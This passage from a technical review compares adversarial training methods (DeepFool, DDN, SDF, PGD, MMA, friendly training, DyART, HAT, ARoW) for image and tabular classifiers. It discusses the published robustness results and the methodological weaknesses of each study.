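But many of the defended models score higher under attack than on clean data, when a successful attack on those models should lower their scores. The problem is clear with logistic regression because its score is linear. An attacker who uses the model's own weights to push a default towards "repaid" can only raise the default's score, which makes it harder to distinguish from a repaid loan. Under attack, the AUC of the PGD-trained version should therefore have fallen below 0.898, but it rose to 0.948. Unless the attack code contained an error, the test examples were almost certainly made to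 fool a different model, probably the undefended one.

Niewzwaag and colleagues' partial explanation is that FGSM and PGD shift the altered features by a fixed amount, which the trained model learns to recognise. The attacks also seem to have altered only the loans that defaulted, since each model's accuracy on repaid loans is the same in the clean, DeepFool and PGD tests. A model could therefore learn that signs of tampering indicate a default, which resembles label leaking in FGSM-trained image classifiers.

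The researchers argue that the smaller gains from DeepFool training instead reflect "genuine boundary hardening", because DeepFool's perturbations have no fixed size. This may be partly right, but the DeepFool-trained logistic regression also scored higher on the PGD test (0.918) than on clean data (0.901), so it too seems to have learned something about the tampering. The study is reasonable evidence that training on one attack's examples helps against ready-made examples from another. It can't establish whether DeepFool or PGD training better protects against an attacker who targets the trained model.

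The much larger *DUMB and DUMBer* (Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues, 2025) compared nine adversarial training strategies across 240 model configurations and 13 attacks. It also can't show whether training on DeepFool examples makes models more robust, because it used DeepFool only as a test attack.

### Network traffic and medical images

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Evaluating Deep Learning Attacks and Defenses in Cybersecurity Systems*, trained intrusion detectors on DeepFool data. Their classifier was a small neural network with hidden layers of 256 and 128 units, which they trained separately on three collections of system or network records: ADFA-LD, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and CIC-IDS2019. They added DeepFool examples to the training data in two proportions, one about five times the other. They then tested the classifier on examples from DeepFool and three other methods:

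- ZOO, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs alone
- a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce realistic fake records
- kernel density estimation, which generates records from a statistical estimate of how the data are distributed

They report that accuracy rose against all four attack methods on all three datasets, and rose more with the larger share of DeepFool data. This suggests that the benefit extends beyond DeepFool examples. However, the study didn't include a PGD-trained baseline or test the models against PGD.

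The starting figures are also hard to interpret. On ADFA-LD, adding DeepFool examples equal to 5% of the dataset reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy from 93.75% to 63.57%. If the test set was a fifth of the data, as in the later defence experiment, the added examples would make up a fifth of the enlarged test set, and accuracy could not fall below 75% even if the classifier got all of them wrong. Ahmed and colleagues also describe the aim as detecting the generated records as anomalies. A detector can get better at that without getting better at telling whether an altered record came from normal or malicious activity.

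*Adversarial Attack and Defence through Adversarial Training and Feature Fusion* describes fine-tuning DarkNet-53, a 53-layer convolutional network, on retinal photographs that show three grades of diabetic eye disease. Three of the four training mixtures were half original images and half images altered by a single attack (FGSM, speckle noise or DeepFool). The fourth contained equal parts of original images and all three kinds of attacked image. None included PGD images. The researchers considered the model trained on the fourth mixture more robust than the one trained on the FGSM mixture, and they attributed this to the larger amount of training data. The result therefore doesn't show whether the DeepFool images helped.

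### How later papers cite the 2015 result

Some later papers describe the original finding as broader than it was. In *Deep Bayesian Image Set Classification*, Mirnateghi, Shah and Bennamoun (2021) write that the DeepFool team found its examples effective for building robust networks "on large-scale datasets", but the fine-tuning experiment used only MNIST and CIFAR-10. *SAR Image Ship Target Detection Adversarial Attack and Defence Generalization Research*, a paper on detecting ships in radar images, also credits DeepFool with improving robustness, without mentioning which networks or tests. These citations add no new evidence, and Yan and colleagues' difficulties on ImageNet are a reason to doubt that the finding holds for large-scale datasets.

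## Do more accurate minimal attacks make better training data?

On a modern network, DeepFool's perturbations are often two to three times longer than necessary, so a more accurate attack might supply better training examples. Rony and colleagues trained networks on DDN examples in 2018, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues later did the same with SDF. Both produced networks far more robust than undefended ones, and the SDF network did better than the DDN network on most tests. But the two teams used different limits on perturbation size and trained for different lengths of time. SDF was also hardly more accurate than DDN on the trained networks, so attack accuracy is probably not the main reason for the difference.

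### Training on DDN examples

Rony and colleagues avoided several weaknesses of the 2015 experiment. They generated new examples against the current network at every training step, using 100 DDN iterations per image. For CIFAR-10 they trained a WRN-28-10, which is much larger than LeNet or NIN. Like the 2015 team, they trained only on perturbed images, but they capped the ℓ2 norm of each perturbation at 2.4 on MNIST and 1 on CIFAR-10.

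Running 100 iterations per image makes each adversarial epoch slow. The seven-step PGD that Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 training needs about a fourteenth as many gradient computations per example. To save time, Rony's team used DDN examples for only the last 30 of the CIFAR-10 network's 230 epochs, keeping the low learning rate from the end of clean training. They trained the MNIST network on DDN examples for all 50 epochs.

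They compared their networks with undefended ones and with the PGD networks that Mądry's team had published. They attacked each test image with C&W, DeepFool and DDN, and kept the smallest perturbation that any of the three found.

| Network | Median smallest perturbation (ℓ2) | Accuracy at the smaller ℓ2 budget | Accuracy at the larger ℓ2 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 1.39 | 40.8% (ε = 1.5) | 9.2% (ε = 2) |
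| MNIST, PGD | 1.83 | 67.3% | 38.6% |
| MNIST, DDN | 2.55 | 87.2% | 74.8% |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 0.12 | 0.1% (ε = 0.5) | 0% (ε = 1) |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.58 | 56.1% | 24.4% |
| CIFAR-10, DDN | 0.82 | 67.6% | 39.9% |

The DDN networks were also slightly more accurate than the PGD networks on clean images, with 99.0% against 98.5% on MNIST and 89.0% against 87.3% on CIFAR-10.

DDN training is clearly better than no defence, and its CIFAR-10 result has held up under a stronger test. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), the paper that introduced AutoAttack, re-tested 49 published models. The DDN network scored 66.4% on the full test set at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, about a point below the original figure, while 13 of the 49 models lost more than ten points.

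The MNIST results also show that comparing training methods by ρ_adv measured with DeepFool can favor the less robust one. With DeepFool alone, the PGD network had a larger median perturbation than the DDN network (5.29 versus 4.18), but the order reversed when the smallest perturbations from all three attacks were used. DeepFool had overestimated the PGD network's median nearly threefold.

### The PGD networks were built for another norm

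The networks trained on minimal examples did better in the table than those trained on fixed-budget ones, but the difference may not be due to the examples being minimal. Rony's team trained their networks against ℓ2 perturbations and tested both sets in the ℓ2 norm, whereas Mądry and colleagues had trained theirs against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

The difference matters because an ℓ2 attacker can concentrate its changes on a few values. If it spreads a perturbation of norm 0.5 evenly over 100 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values, each value changes by 0.05, or about 13/255. DDN training allowed changes that large, but the PGD network's training did not. On MNIST, a perturbation of norm 1.5 spread evenly over 16 pixels changes each by 0.375, which is also more than the PGD network's training allowed.

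Testing in the ℓ∞ norm reverses the ranking. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* reports that the CIFAR-10 PGD network is 44.0% accurate under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured 29.6% for the DDN network, using 1,000 test images instead of all 10,000. Each network does better in the norm used to train it, so neither result is much evidence for whether minimal or fixed-budget examples are better. A PGD network trained in the ℓ2 norm would be a fairer comparison, and such networks come much closer to the DDN network or surpass it.

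An earlier PGD test had greatly overstated the ℓ2 robustness of the MNIST PGD network. Mądry's team had run that test as a side experiment and reported "quite good accuracy" on MNIST even at a budget of 4.5. When Rony's team tested the network with minimal attacks, they found errors within a distance of 1.83 for half of the digits.

The networks' designs differed too. On CIFAR-10 this probably favoured the PGD network, which had 34 layers to the DDN network's 28.

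### What the norm cap does

Capping the perturbation size combines minimal-perturbation training with fixed-budget training. If the nearest misclassified image lies beyond the cap, the network trains on an image at the cap's distance that it already classifies correctly, much as it would with a fixed budget.

The table compares the length of the training perturbation for four images, assuming that every attack works perfectly and that the fixed-budget attack uses its whole budget.

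| Distance to the nearest error | Minimal, no cap | Minimal, cap of 1 | Fixed budget of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (already misclassified) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |

Capped training is therefore gentler than fixed-budget training on the hardest images for the network. When the network already misclassifies an image, DDN reduces its trial length by 5% at each of the 100 iterations, from 1 to less than 0.01, so the network trains on an almost clean image. PGD would push the same image further into the wrong region. This may be one reason why DDN training only slightly reduces accuracy on clean images.

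As margins grow during training, the cap shortens more perturbations, and minimal training becomes largely fixed-budget training. An undefended WRN-28-10 has a median margin of about 0.12, so a cap of 1 affects almost no images at the start of fine-tuning. By the end, 39.9% of test images had margins above 1. If the training images were similar, the cap was then shortening about two in five perturbations. On MNIST, the final median margin of 2.55 was above the cap of 2.4, so more than half of the perturbations would have been at the cap.

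Without a cap, the perturbations would keep growing as the margins widened, and some would eventually change what an image shows. In one example from Rony and colleagues, the smallest perturbation that fools their trained MNIST network makes a 0 look like a 6.

Neither team reports trying more than one cap on the same dataset, so it is unclear how much the robustness depends on the cap.

### Training on SDF examples

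Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also trained a WRN-28-10 on clean CIFAR-10 images for 200 epochs, but then trained it on SDF examples for 60 more. They limited the attack to six iterations and the perturbations to an ℓ2 norm of 2.6. They describe the procedure as similar to that of Rony's team, but their norm limit is more than two and a half times the one Rony's team used for CIFAR-10, and their adversarial phase is twice as long.

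They compared their network with the published DDN network under AutoAttack, using 1,000 test images for each budget:

| Test | DDN training | SDF training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 89.1% | 90.8% |
| ℓ2, ε = 0.3 | 78.1% | 83.1% |
| ℓ2, ε = 0.4 | 73.0% | 79.7% |
| ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | 67.5% | 68.1% |
| ℓ2, ε = 0.6 | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 6/255 | 45.0% | 47.5% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 29.6% | 38.1% |
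| ℓ∞, ε = 10/255 | 17.6% | 25.4% |

The SDF network did better on every test, but its lead varied a lot. At the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, it got only six more images right out of 1,000, which could easily be chance. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, it got 85 more right, too many to be explained by the choice of test images. It was still less accurate there than the ℓ∞ PGD network, at 44.0%.

The SDF network's ℓ2 results are also oddly uneven. Its accuracy falls by 3.4 points between budgets of 0.3 and 0.4, by 11.6 points between 0.4 and 0.5, and by 4.2 points between 0.5 and 0.6, while the DDN network loses between 5 and 6 points at each step. Many of the SDF network's margins could lie between 0.4 and 0.5, but one of its figures may also be wrong, so relying heavily on any single row would be unwise.

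SDF training has a larger advantage under minimal attacks. Under the SDF attack, the median perturbation needed to fool the network was 1.01 after SDF training and 0.73 after DDN training. The gap was similar under DDN, at 1.02 against 0.73, and slightly larger under ALMA, another minimal attack, at 1.06 against 0.71. A fourth attack, FMN, gave 1.43 for both networks. This is weak evidence that the networks are equally robust, because FMN's perturbations were so much larger than the other attacks' that it was clearly failing to find smaller ones that would also fool the network.

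SDF training may have mainly moved the boundary away from images that were already fairly far from it. That would explain these results, because it would raise the median margin without improving accuracy at 0.5 much. PGD training with large ℓ2 budgets had a similar effect in experiments by Ding and colleagues, but clean accuracy was only 65.2% at a budget of 2.5, compared with 90.8% for SDF training with a cap of 2.6. Much of this contrast comes from the cap, which most SDF perturbations would never have reached because the median margin was about 1. SDF training was therefore much closer to pure minimal training than DDN training was.

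Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also checked whether their network had only learned to resist SDF. If it had, other attacks should have found shorter perturbations than SDF did. On average, none did, so the improvement isn't the result of testing the network with the same attack used to train it.

The SDF network's scores are also closer to linear around each image. Its average curvature, relative to the size of the gradient, was 1.7, compared with 4.3 for the DDN network. Dividing by the size of the gradient matters because shrinking all of a network's scores reduces its raw curvature without moving the decision boundary. The lower relative curvature is consistent with greater robustness, but it doesn't show whether the attack, the cap or the longer training caused the difference.

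### Was the more accurate attack responsible?

If accuracy were the reason, SDF should have found noticeably shorter perturbations than DDN on the networks in training. On an undefended WRN-28-10 it did, with a median of 0.09 against DDN's 0.13. But the advantage almost vanished after adversarial training:

| Network under attack | DDN attack, mean / median | SDF attack, mean / median |
|---|---|---|
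| DDN-trained | 0.86 / 0.73 | 0.81 / 0.73 |
| SDF-trained | 1.09 / 1.02 | 1.06 / 1.01 |

A difference of a few percent in the training perturbations seems too small to widen the median margin by 38%. But accuracy may matter most in the first few epochs, when the gap between the attacks is largest. SDF also kept a clear lead on some other adversarially trained networks, such as an ImageNet ResNet-50, where its median was 0.80 and DDN's was 1.10. For the two CIFAR-10 networks compared here, however, the larger cap and the extra 30 epochs are at least as plausible an explanation for the wider margin.

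The cap could matter because DDN training stops following the boundary once an image's margin passes 1 and keeps training at distance 1, while SDF training follows it up to 2.6. The higher cap should widen the larger margins, which is roughly where the SDF network has its advantage. Training a network on DDN examples with a cap of 2.6 for 60 epochs would test this, but the SDF paper compares its network only with the published DDN one.

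SDF's advantage in speed is more certain. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues timed SDF at 2.9 seconds and DDN at 12.4 seconds on one adversarially trained WRN-28-10, where SDF also found smaller perturbations. Even if the two attacks produced equally good training data, SDF could produce it faster.

Neither team trained a network on DeepFool examples under the same conditions. That comparison would matter most for the original 2015 idea, because DeepFool's errors on large networks are far bigger than the difference between DDN and SDF. It would show whether training on perturbations two or three times too long is much worse or nearly as good.

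The SDF team didn't train a PGD network either. They compared their network with the DDN one because, they say, DDN training had already proved more robust than PGD training. That reasoning depends on the uneven comparison between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training, so SDF's lead over DDN and DDN's lead over PGD don't together show that SDF training beats PGD training. The SDF paper claims only that training on minimal examples "can potentially outperform" PGD training.

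Both networks are also much less robust than the current best model. In *RobustBench*, the public ranking maintained by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, the top model at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is 85.0% accurate under attack, about 17 points above the SDF network. That model is much larger and was trained with images generated by a diffusion model, so the gap isn't due only to the choice of attack.

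### Fine-tuning without minimal examples

The DDN and SDF networks for CIFAR-10 both began as ordinary networks and became robust in a fairly short phase of adversarial training. Fixed-budget examples can do this too, so it is not a special strength of minimal examples, even though those start close to the image and move farther away as the margin grows.

In *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020) took networks trained on clean images and fine-tuned them on PGD examples for only ten epochs. They believed they were the first to make a pre-trained network robust without retraining it from scratch, although the DeepFool team had done something similar on a small scale five years earlier. In *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, Gupta, Dube and Verma replaced the early part of PGD training with clean training and kept the total number of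 epochs the same. The table shows accuracy on clean images and under PGD. The attack budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), 2/255 for ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST.

| Study and network | PGD from the start, clean / attacked | Clean first, then PGD, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Jeddi and colleagues, CIFAR-10, wide residual networks | 87.3% / 45.8% | 88.2% / 51.7% |
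| Jeddi and colleagues, CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 62% / 20.5% | 68.2% / 23.3% |
| Jeddi and colleagues, ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 68.0% / 45.0% | 69.5% / 43.0% |
| Gupta and colleagues, CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 86.8% / 48.5% | 87.9% / 49.7% |
| Gupta and colleagues, CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 73.8% / 37.0% | 72.8% / 40.4% |
| Gupta and colleagues, MNIST, small convolutional | 98.2% / 91.4% | 98.2% / 91.9% |

Starting training with clean images usually did not harm robustness and often improved it slightly. It also saved a lot of time; Gupta and colleagues cut training for the WRN-28-10 from 14.7 hours to 7.8. Their comparison is better controlled than that of Jeddi and colleagues, whose CIFAR-10 baseline was a published result for a slightly deeper network. Both studies tested robustness mainly with PGD, the attack used in training, so AutoAttack would probably give lower figures.

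Gupta and colleagues found a likely reason why the early adversarial examples are unnecessary. They tested a finished PGD-trained network on examples made against earlier versions of the same network. It classified examples from the first epochs almost as accurately as clean images, so it could learn little from them.

The two studies seem to conflict on how long clean training should last. Gupta and colleagues got worse results when they switched to PGD after the first cut in the learning rate, and they advise against starting from a fully trained network. Jeddi and colleagues started from fully trained networks and succeeded. The learning rate probably explains the difference. When Gupta's team switched late, the rate was too low for the network to adapt, whereas Jeddi's team raised the rate again over the first few epochs and then reduced it quickly.

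Rony and colleagues also switched late when training the DDN network, and they kept the learning rate at 0.0008, about the same as Gupta's rate after its second cut. DDN training still succeeded, perhaps because its perturbations start small and the network can adapt to them gradually. But a better schedule might have made the DDN network more robust, in which case some of SDF's advantage could be due to its longer training.

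But longer training doesn't always make a network more robust. When Jeddi and colleagues held the learning rate at each level for more epochs, their network became more robust on the training images but less robust on the test images. The 30 extra epochs could therefore have made the SDF network either more or less robust.

Robustness also depends on the clean network that adversarial training starts from. Jeddi and colleagues pre-trained a CIFAR-10 network with 500,000 additional images and fine-tuned it on the usual 50,000, which raised its accuracy under attack from 51.7% to 52.8%. On ImageNet, starting from a ResNet-50 pre-trained with about a billion extra images raised accuracy under attack from 43.0% to 50.5%, with the same ten epochs of PGD. The DDN and SDF teams' data differed far less than this, but they pre-trained their networks separately. A fair test of the two attacks would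 have to start both from the same clean network.

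## Does giving each example its own budget beat one budget for all?

Ordinary PGD training uses the same perturbation budget for every image, however close the image is to the decision boundary. Several methods instead fit the attack to each image, as minimal-perturbation training does. Most make the network more accurate on clean images or less sensitive to a badly chosen budget. Their gains in robustness at the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 are smaller and less consistent.

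### How MMA training sets the budgets

Ding and colleagues had proved that training at an image's own margin widens that margin. Their method, max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, tries to do this for every image the network gets right. It aims to minimise

Σ max(0, d_max − margin) over correctly classified images + β Σ loss over misclassified images

where β balances the two sums. Once an image's margin reaches the cap, d_max, widening it further brings no benefit. A misclassified image has no margin to widen, so the network simply learns to classify it.

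For each batch of training images, the method works like this:

1. Separate the images that the network currently gets right from those it gets wrong.
2. Attack each correctly classified image with PGD, using a budget stored for that image. All the stored budgets start at a small minimum.
3. Search along the direction PGD found for the point where the answer changes. If PGD fooled the network, this point lies between the image and the PGD example. If PGD failed, search farther out, up to a maximum length.
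4. Store the distance to that point as the image's budget for the next epoch.
5. Update the network. Misclassified images contribute their ordinary clean loss. Correctly classified images contribute a third of their clean loss, plus two thirds of the loss at the boundary point if that point is closer than d_max.

Suppose an image has a stored budget of 4/255, but the boundary is 6/255 away in PGD's search direction. PGD doesn't reach the boundary, so the search continues outwards, and the network trains on the point at 6/255. In the next epoch, PGD starts with a budget of 6/255.

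PGD searches for the point with the highest loss within its budget, which may not lie in the direction of the nearest error. Storing a budget for each example should help. When that budget equals the example's true margin, the highest-loss point within it is the nearest boundary point, so PGD and a minimal-perturbation attack search for the same point. Ding and colleagues note that DDN could also supply the adversarial examples.

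When an image's margin exceeds d_max, MMA training drops the perturbed image and uses only the clean loss until the margin falls below d_max again. When the margin exceeds the cap in DDN training, the network still trains on an image perturbed to the cap's distance.

Ding and colleagues added the clean loss for correctly classified images because, in early experiments without it, the loss hardly changed along the line from an image to its attacked version. PGD follows the slope of the loss, so it finds the boundary less reliably when the loss is nearly flat, and the training examples get worse. Lowering the loss at the clean image makes the slope steeper.

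A flat loss can also make a network look more robust than it is, because the test attack, too, has little gradient to follow. To check for this, the researchers ran a gradient-free attack on 100 test images, and it never succeeded where PGD had failed.

### MMA training against PGD training and TRADES

The table shows the published CIFAR-10 results under ℓ∞ attack. The number after each name is d_max for MMA and the training budget for PGD, in units of 1/255. A model failed on an image if any of a large set of PGD attacks worked, including attacks made against other networks. The last column averages clean accuracy and accuracy at eight budgets from 4/255 to 32/255.

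| Network | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-8 | 85.1% | 67.7% | 46.5% | 12.3% | 27.3% |
| PGD-16 | 68.9% | 58.0% | 46.1% | 22.7% | 28.3% |
| MMA-12 | 88.6% | 68.0% | 43.4% | 11.5% | 26.9% |
| MMA-32 | 84.4% | 64.8% | 47.2% | 18.9% | 29.4% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 71.0% | 52.9% | 18.2% | 30.5% |

At 8/255, MMA-32 beat PGD-8 by only 0.7 percentage points, which could be ordinary variation between training runs. MMA-32's higher average comes from larger budgets, and at 4/255 it was nearly three points less accurate than PGD-8.

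Individual budgets look better when compared with PGD-16. Doubling the PGD budget from 8/255 to 16/255 raised accuracy at 16/255 by about ten points but reduced clean accuracy by 16 points. MMA-32 achieved nearly two thirds of that gain and lost less than one point of clean accuracy.

MMA training was also much less sensitive to its main setting, d_max, which caps each image's budget. Raising d_max from 12/255 to 32/255 reduced clean accuracy by about four points, whereas PGD training with a fixed budget of 24/255 failed altogether. Setting the cap too high has little effect because each image's budget depends on where the decision boundary is. This is useful when the attack size is unknown.

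But MMA-32 had a lower average than TRADES, which uses one budget for all images. TRADES trains on clean images and adds a penalty when the network's predictions for a clean image and its attacked version differ. TRADES led MMA-32 by almost six points at 8/255 and fell behind only at 16/255 and above. Ding and colleagues downloaded the TRADES network instead of training one themselves, so TRADES's advantage may not come entirely from the method. They suggest the two methods could be combined.

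The benefit of individual budgets is clearer in the margins of hard images. MMA training with d_max at an ℓ2 distance of 3.0 left 20.4% of the sampled training images with margins below 0.05, compared with 37.8% for PGD training at 2.5. PGD training also pushed some other margins beyond 2.5.

This comparison puts PGD at a severe disadvantage, because a budget of 2.5 is large enough to reduce clean accuracy sharply. At a budget of 0.5, PGD training probably left far fewer images with almost no margin.

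### Stopping PGD early

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, proposed a simpler way to fit the attack to each image. Their friendly adversarial training runs PGD until the network misclassifies the perturbed image, then allows at most τ more steps. The attack stops immediately if τ = 0, and the method becomes ordinary PGD training if τ equals the full number of steps.

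All images still share an upper limit ε, but many perturbations stop short of it. With ten-step PGD and τ set to 1, if PGD first fools the network after three steps, the network trains on the result of the fourth. If PGD never fools it, the network trains on the result of the tenth. When τ is 0, an image the network already misclassifies stays unchanged, much as in MMA training.

The attack becomes stronger during training without a preset schedule. As the network becomes more robust, PGD needs more steps to fool it, so the training examples move farther from the original images. Zhang and colleagues found that the average number of gradient computations per image rose gradually over 100 epochs, with small jumps whenever they cut the learning rate. Early stopping saves the most computation near the start of training and when τ is small.

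#### The argument about mixed classes

Zhang and colleagues argue that full-strength PGD makes training unnecessarily hard because it pushes images deep into regions occupied by other classes. If attacked cat images end up among unmodified dog images, the network has to separate two overlapping groups. Stopping the attack near the decision boundary avoids most of the overlap.

To illustrate this, they trained an eight-layer network on two CIFAR-10 classes and plotted the output of its seventh layer in two dimensions. Clean images from the two classes formed separate groups, while 20-step PGD examples were heavily mixed. Examples from PGD with τ = 0 were much less mixed. These plots are weak evidence that mixing harms training. The seventh layer is just before the output layer, so images that the network confidently misclassifies will almost inevitably appear among the other class.

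A theoretical argument also supports training on friendly examples. Robust accuracy counts each misclassified image as one error, however high its loss is. The lowest loss among the misclassified points within the budget, plus a small allowance for confidence, is therefore enough to bound the number of errors, and it gives a tighter bound than the highest loss. This makes friendly examples a reasonable choice, but it doesn't show that training on them produces a more robust network.

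Experiments at large budgets support the argument better. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each method at a range of ℓ∞ limits. Ordinary PGD training basically failed above 0.06, or about 15/255. Friendly training kept working at larger limits, although with τ = 3 it also deteriorated above 0.09. Friendly training gave higher clean accuracy at every limit, and its lead grew with the limit. Neither method did well against the C&W attack when the training limit exceeded 0.075.

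The effect of τ is directly relevant to minimal-perturbation training. Stopping at the first error gave the best clean accuracy but lower robustness. Taking one or two extra steps raised robustness. With more steps, robustness levelled off while clean accuracy kept falling. In these experiments, the most useful examples were therefore slightly beyond the decision boundary.

#### Results on larger networks

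Zhang and colleagues also tested wide residual networks with 32 and 34 layers. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a test budget of about 8/255.

| Training | Clean | 20-step PGD | C&W, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| Friendly, limit 8/255 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 46.8% |
| Friendly, limit 16/255 | 87.0% | 49.9% | 48.7% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 56.6% | 54.5% |
| Friendly TRADES, limit 8/255 | 86.6% | 56.0% | 54.3% |
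| Friendly TRADES, limit 16/255 | 84.4% | 57.1% | 54.4% |

At a limit of 8/255, early stopping raised clean accuracy by about two points and left robustness roughly unchanged. Doubling the limit used up the gain in clean accuracy but made the network four points more robust than the PGD network under PGD. For TRADES, the same change added only half a point under PGD and nothing under C&W.

The four-point gain is less certain than it looks because Zhang and colleagues used the PGD result from Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network instead of retraining that network with their own settings. Their conclusion that networks can become robust without losing accuracy on ordinary images holds only in comparison with PGD training. An undefended network of similar size reaches about 95% on those images, so friendly training still loses some accuracy, though less than PGD training does.

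### Boundaries that move the wrong way

Even with a suitable budget for each image, an update that widens one image's margin can narrow another's. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, measured how often this happens. They defined the speed of the boundary relative to an image as the rate at which its margin grows:

speed = (∇_θ φ · θ′) / ‖∇ₓφ‖

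Here φ is the correct-class score minus the highest wrong-class score at the nearest boundary point, and θ′ is the direction in which training moves the weights. If the update raises φ at that point, the boundary moves away from the image and the speed is positive. The boundary moves faster where φ is flatter. The formula is closely related to the margin result of Ding and colleagues, but it works for any update and also covers the ℓ∞ norm, where the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

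Xu and colleagues applied one step of PGD training at 8/255 to two partly trained ResNet-18 networks, one trained on clean images and one already fairly robust. They used the FAB attack to find each image's nearest boundary point. Among correctly classified images with margins below 8/255, 28.8% in the first network and 29.4% in the second were closer to the boundary after the step. These images were in the batch used for the update, so the step reduced margins on some of the same images it trained on. The measurement covers only one step on one batch, and later steps might restore the lost margin.

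Their remedy is dynamics-aware robust training, or DyART. It trains on the clean loss plus a cost for each margin R:

cost = exp(−αR)/α if R is below a threshold r₀, and 0 otherwise

The loss falls as the margin grows, and falls fastest when the margin is small, so the network should gain more from widening a small margin than a large one. MMA training, by contrast, treats all margins below its cap alike. Xu and colleagues point out that it also leaves out the denominator in the speed formula, so its updates don't follow the true gradient of the average margin.

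How strongly DyART favours small margins depends on α. The CIFAR-10 experiments used α = 3 and a threshold of r₀ = 16/255. If margins were measured on the 0 to 1 pixel scale, as the threshold suggests, the push on an image with almost no margin was only about 1.2 times that on an image just below the threshold. In Deep Defense, the exponential could differ by a factor of 40 between images. Ignoring images beyond the threshold may therefore matter more in DyART than the shape of the loss below it.

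Finding exact boundary points for every training image would take too much computation, because FAB has to check the boundary with every other class. Xu and colleagues replaced the highest wrong-class score with a smooth combination of all the wrong-class scores. This creates a single "soft" boundary, slightly closer to the image than the real one, so the soft margin is a lower bound on the true margin. Each search still took 20 iterations. DyART also needs some correctly classified images to start from, so training began with ten epochs on clean images.

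DyART reduced the conflict between images without eliminating it. In the network trained on clean images, 15.3% of the most vulnerable images (those with margins below 4/255) lost margin with DyART, compared with 29.2% with PGD training. After full training, a DyART network was 1.5 points more accurate than a PGD network under AutoAttack at 8/255, with almost the same clean accuracy. In the same test, a network trained with MMA was much less accurate than both.

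### Margins that grow too far

In *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, by contrast, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) found that adversarial training widens margins more than necessary in some adversarial directions, and they blamed this for the loss of clean accuracy.

Their helper-based adversarial training (HAT) adds a third term to TRADES. Yang, Kong and Kim (2022) give the full loss in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*:

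clean loss + λ · (difference between predictions at x and x + δ) + γ · (loss at x + 2δ with a helper label)

The perturbation δ comes from PGD, and the helper label is the class that an undefended network assigns to x + δ. Suppose x shows a cat, and the undefended network classifies x + δ as a dog. The second term trains the new network to classify x + δ as a cat, while the third trains it to classify x + 2δ as a dog. With a training budget of 8/255, this favours a boundary between 8/255 and 16/255 along δ.

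A person would probably still see a cat at x + 2δ, so the helper label is deliberately wrong. HAT uses it to limit the margin by pulling the boundary back, whereas MMA training only stops widening the margin once it reaches d_max.

*Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) links this problem to class mixing. As the shared budget increases, more images end up with excessive margins, and attacked images that started near the boundary land among natural images of other classes. A single budget can therefore be too large for some images even when the average margin looks reasonable.

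It is hard to know how large each margin should be. *Increasing-Margin Adversarial (IMA) Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020) describes a method that estimates a margin for each training image and raises the maximum allowed margin during training. If the estimate is too high, the boundary moves too far from the image and into another class's region. Accuracy on new images then falls, even if training accuracy does not change. The researchers saw this gradual decline in their validation results. The same risk applies to any method that keeps widening margins, including minimal-perturbation training without a cap.

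Yang and colleagues compared HAT with TRADES in the same set-up, training a 34-layer wide residual network three times with each method. On CIFAR-10, HAT had higher clean accuracy than TRADES (87.0% versus 85.9%) and the same accuracy under 20-step PGD (56.8%). This agrees with Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's claim that HAT improves accuracy without reducing robustness. On CIFAR-100, however, HAT had lower clean accuracy (60.4% versus 62.2%), and its accuracy under PGD was only 0.3 points higher.

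HAT's gains on CIFAR-10 were also uneven across classes. On the worst class, clean accuracy was 67.1% with TRADES and 65.4% with HAT, and accuracy under ten-step PGD was 27.1% with TRADES and 24.2% with HAT. Limiting margins may help most classes while making the hardest one more vulnerable.

#### Changing the weight instead of the budget

Yang and colleagues' own method, ARoW, uses one budget for all images but weights each image separately. It multiplies the TRADES penalty by the total probability the network assigns to the wrong classes on the attacked image, so vulnerable images count for more. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 87.7% on clean images and 58.4% under PGD, both higher than HAT's. Its clean accuracy on the worst class was 74.5%.

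Most of ARoW's improvement over TRADES was on images that had been easy to attack. The researchers divided the test images into four groups according to how confidently a PGD-trained network classified them under attack. In the least robust group, the TRADES network resisted attacks on 317 images and the ARoW network on 357. In the most robust group, the totals were 3,524 and 3,529.

Some of ARoW's advantage came from softening the training labels. With the same softened labels, TRADES reached 86.3% accuracy on clean images and 57.5% under PGD, closing part of the gap. The remaining difference suggests that treating images individually can help even when they all share a budget. It also fits the results of friendly training, because an image can be given more weight in the update without a stronger attack.

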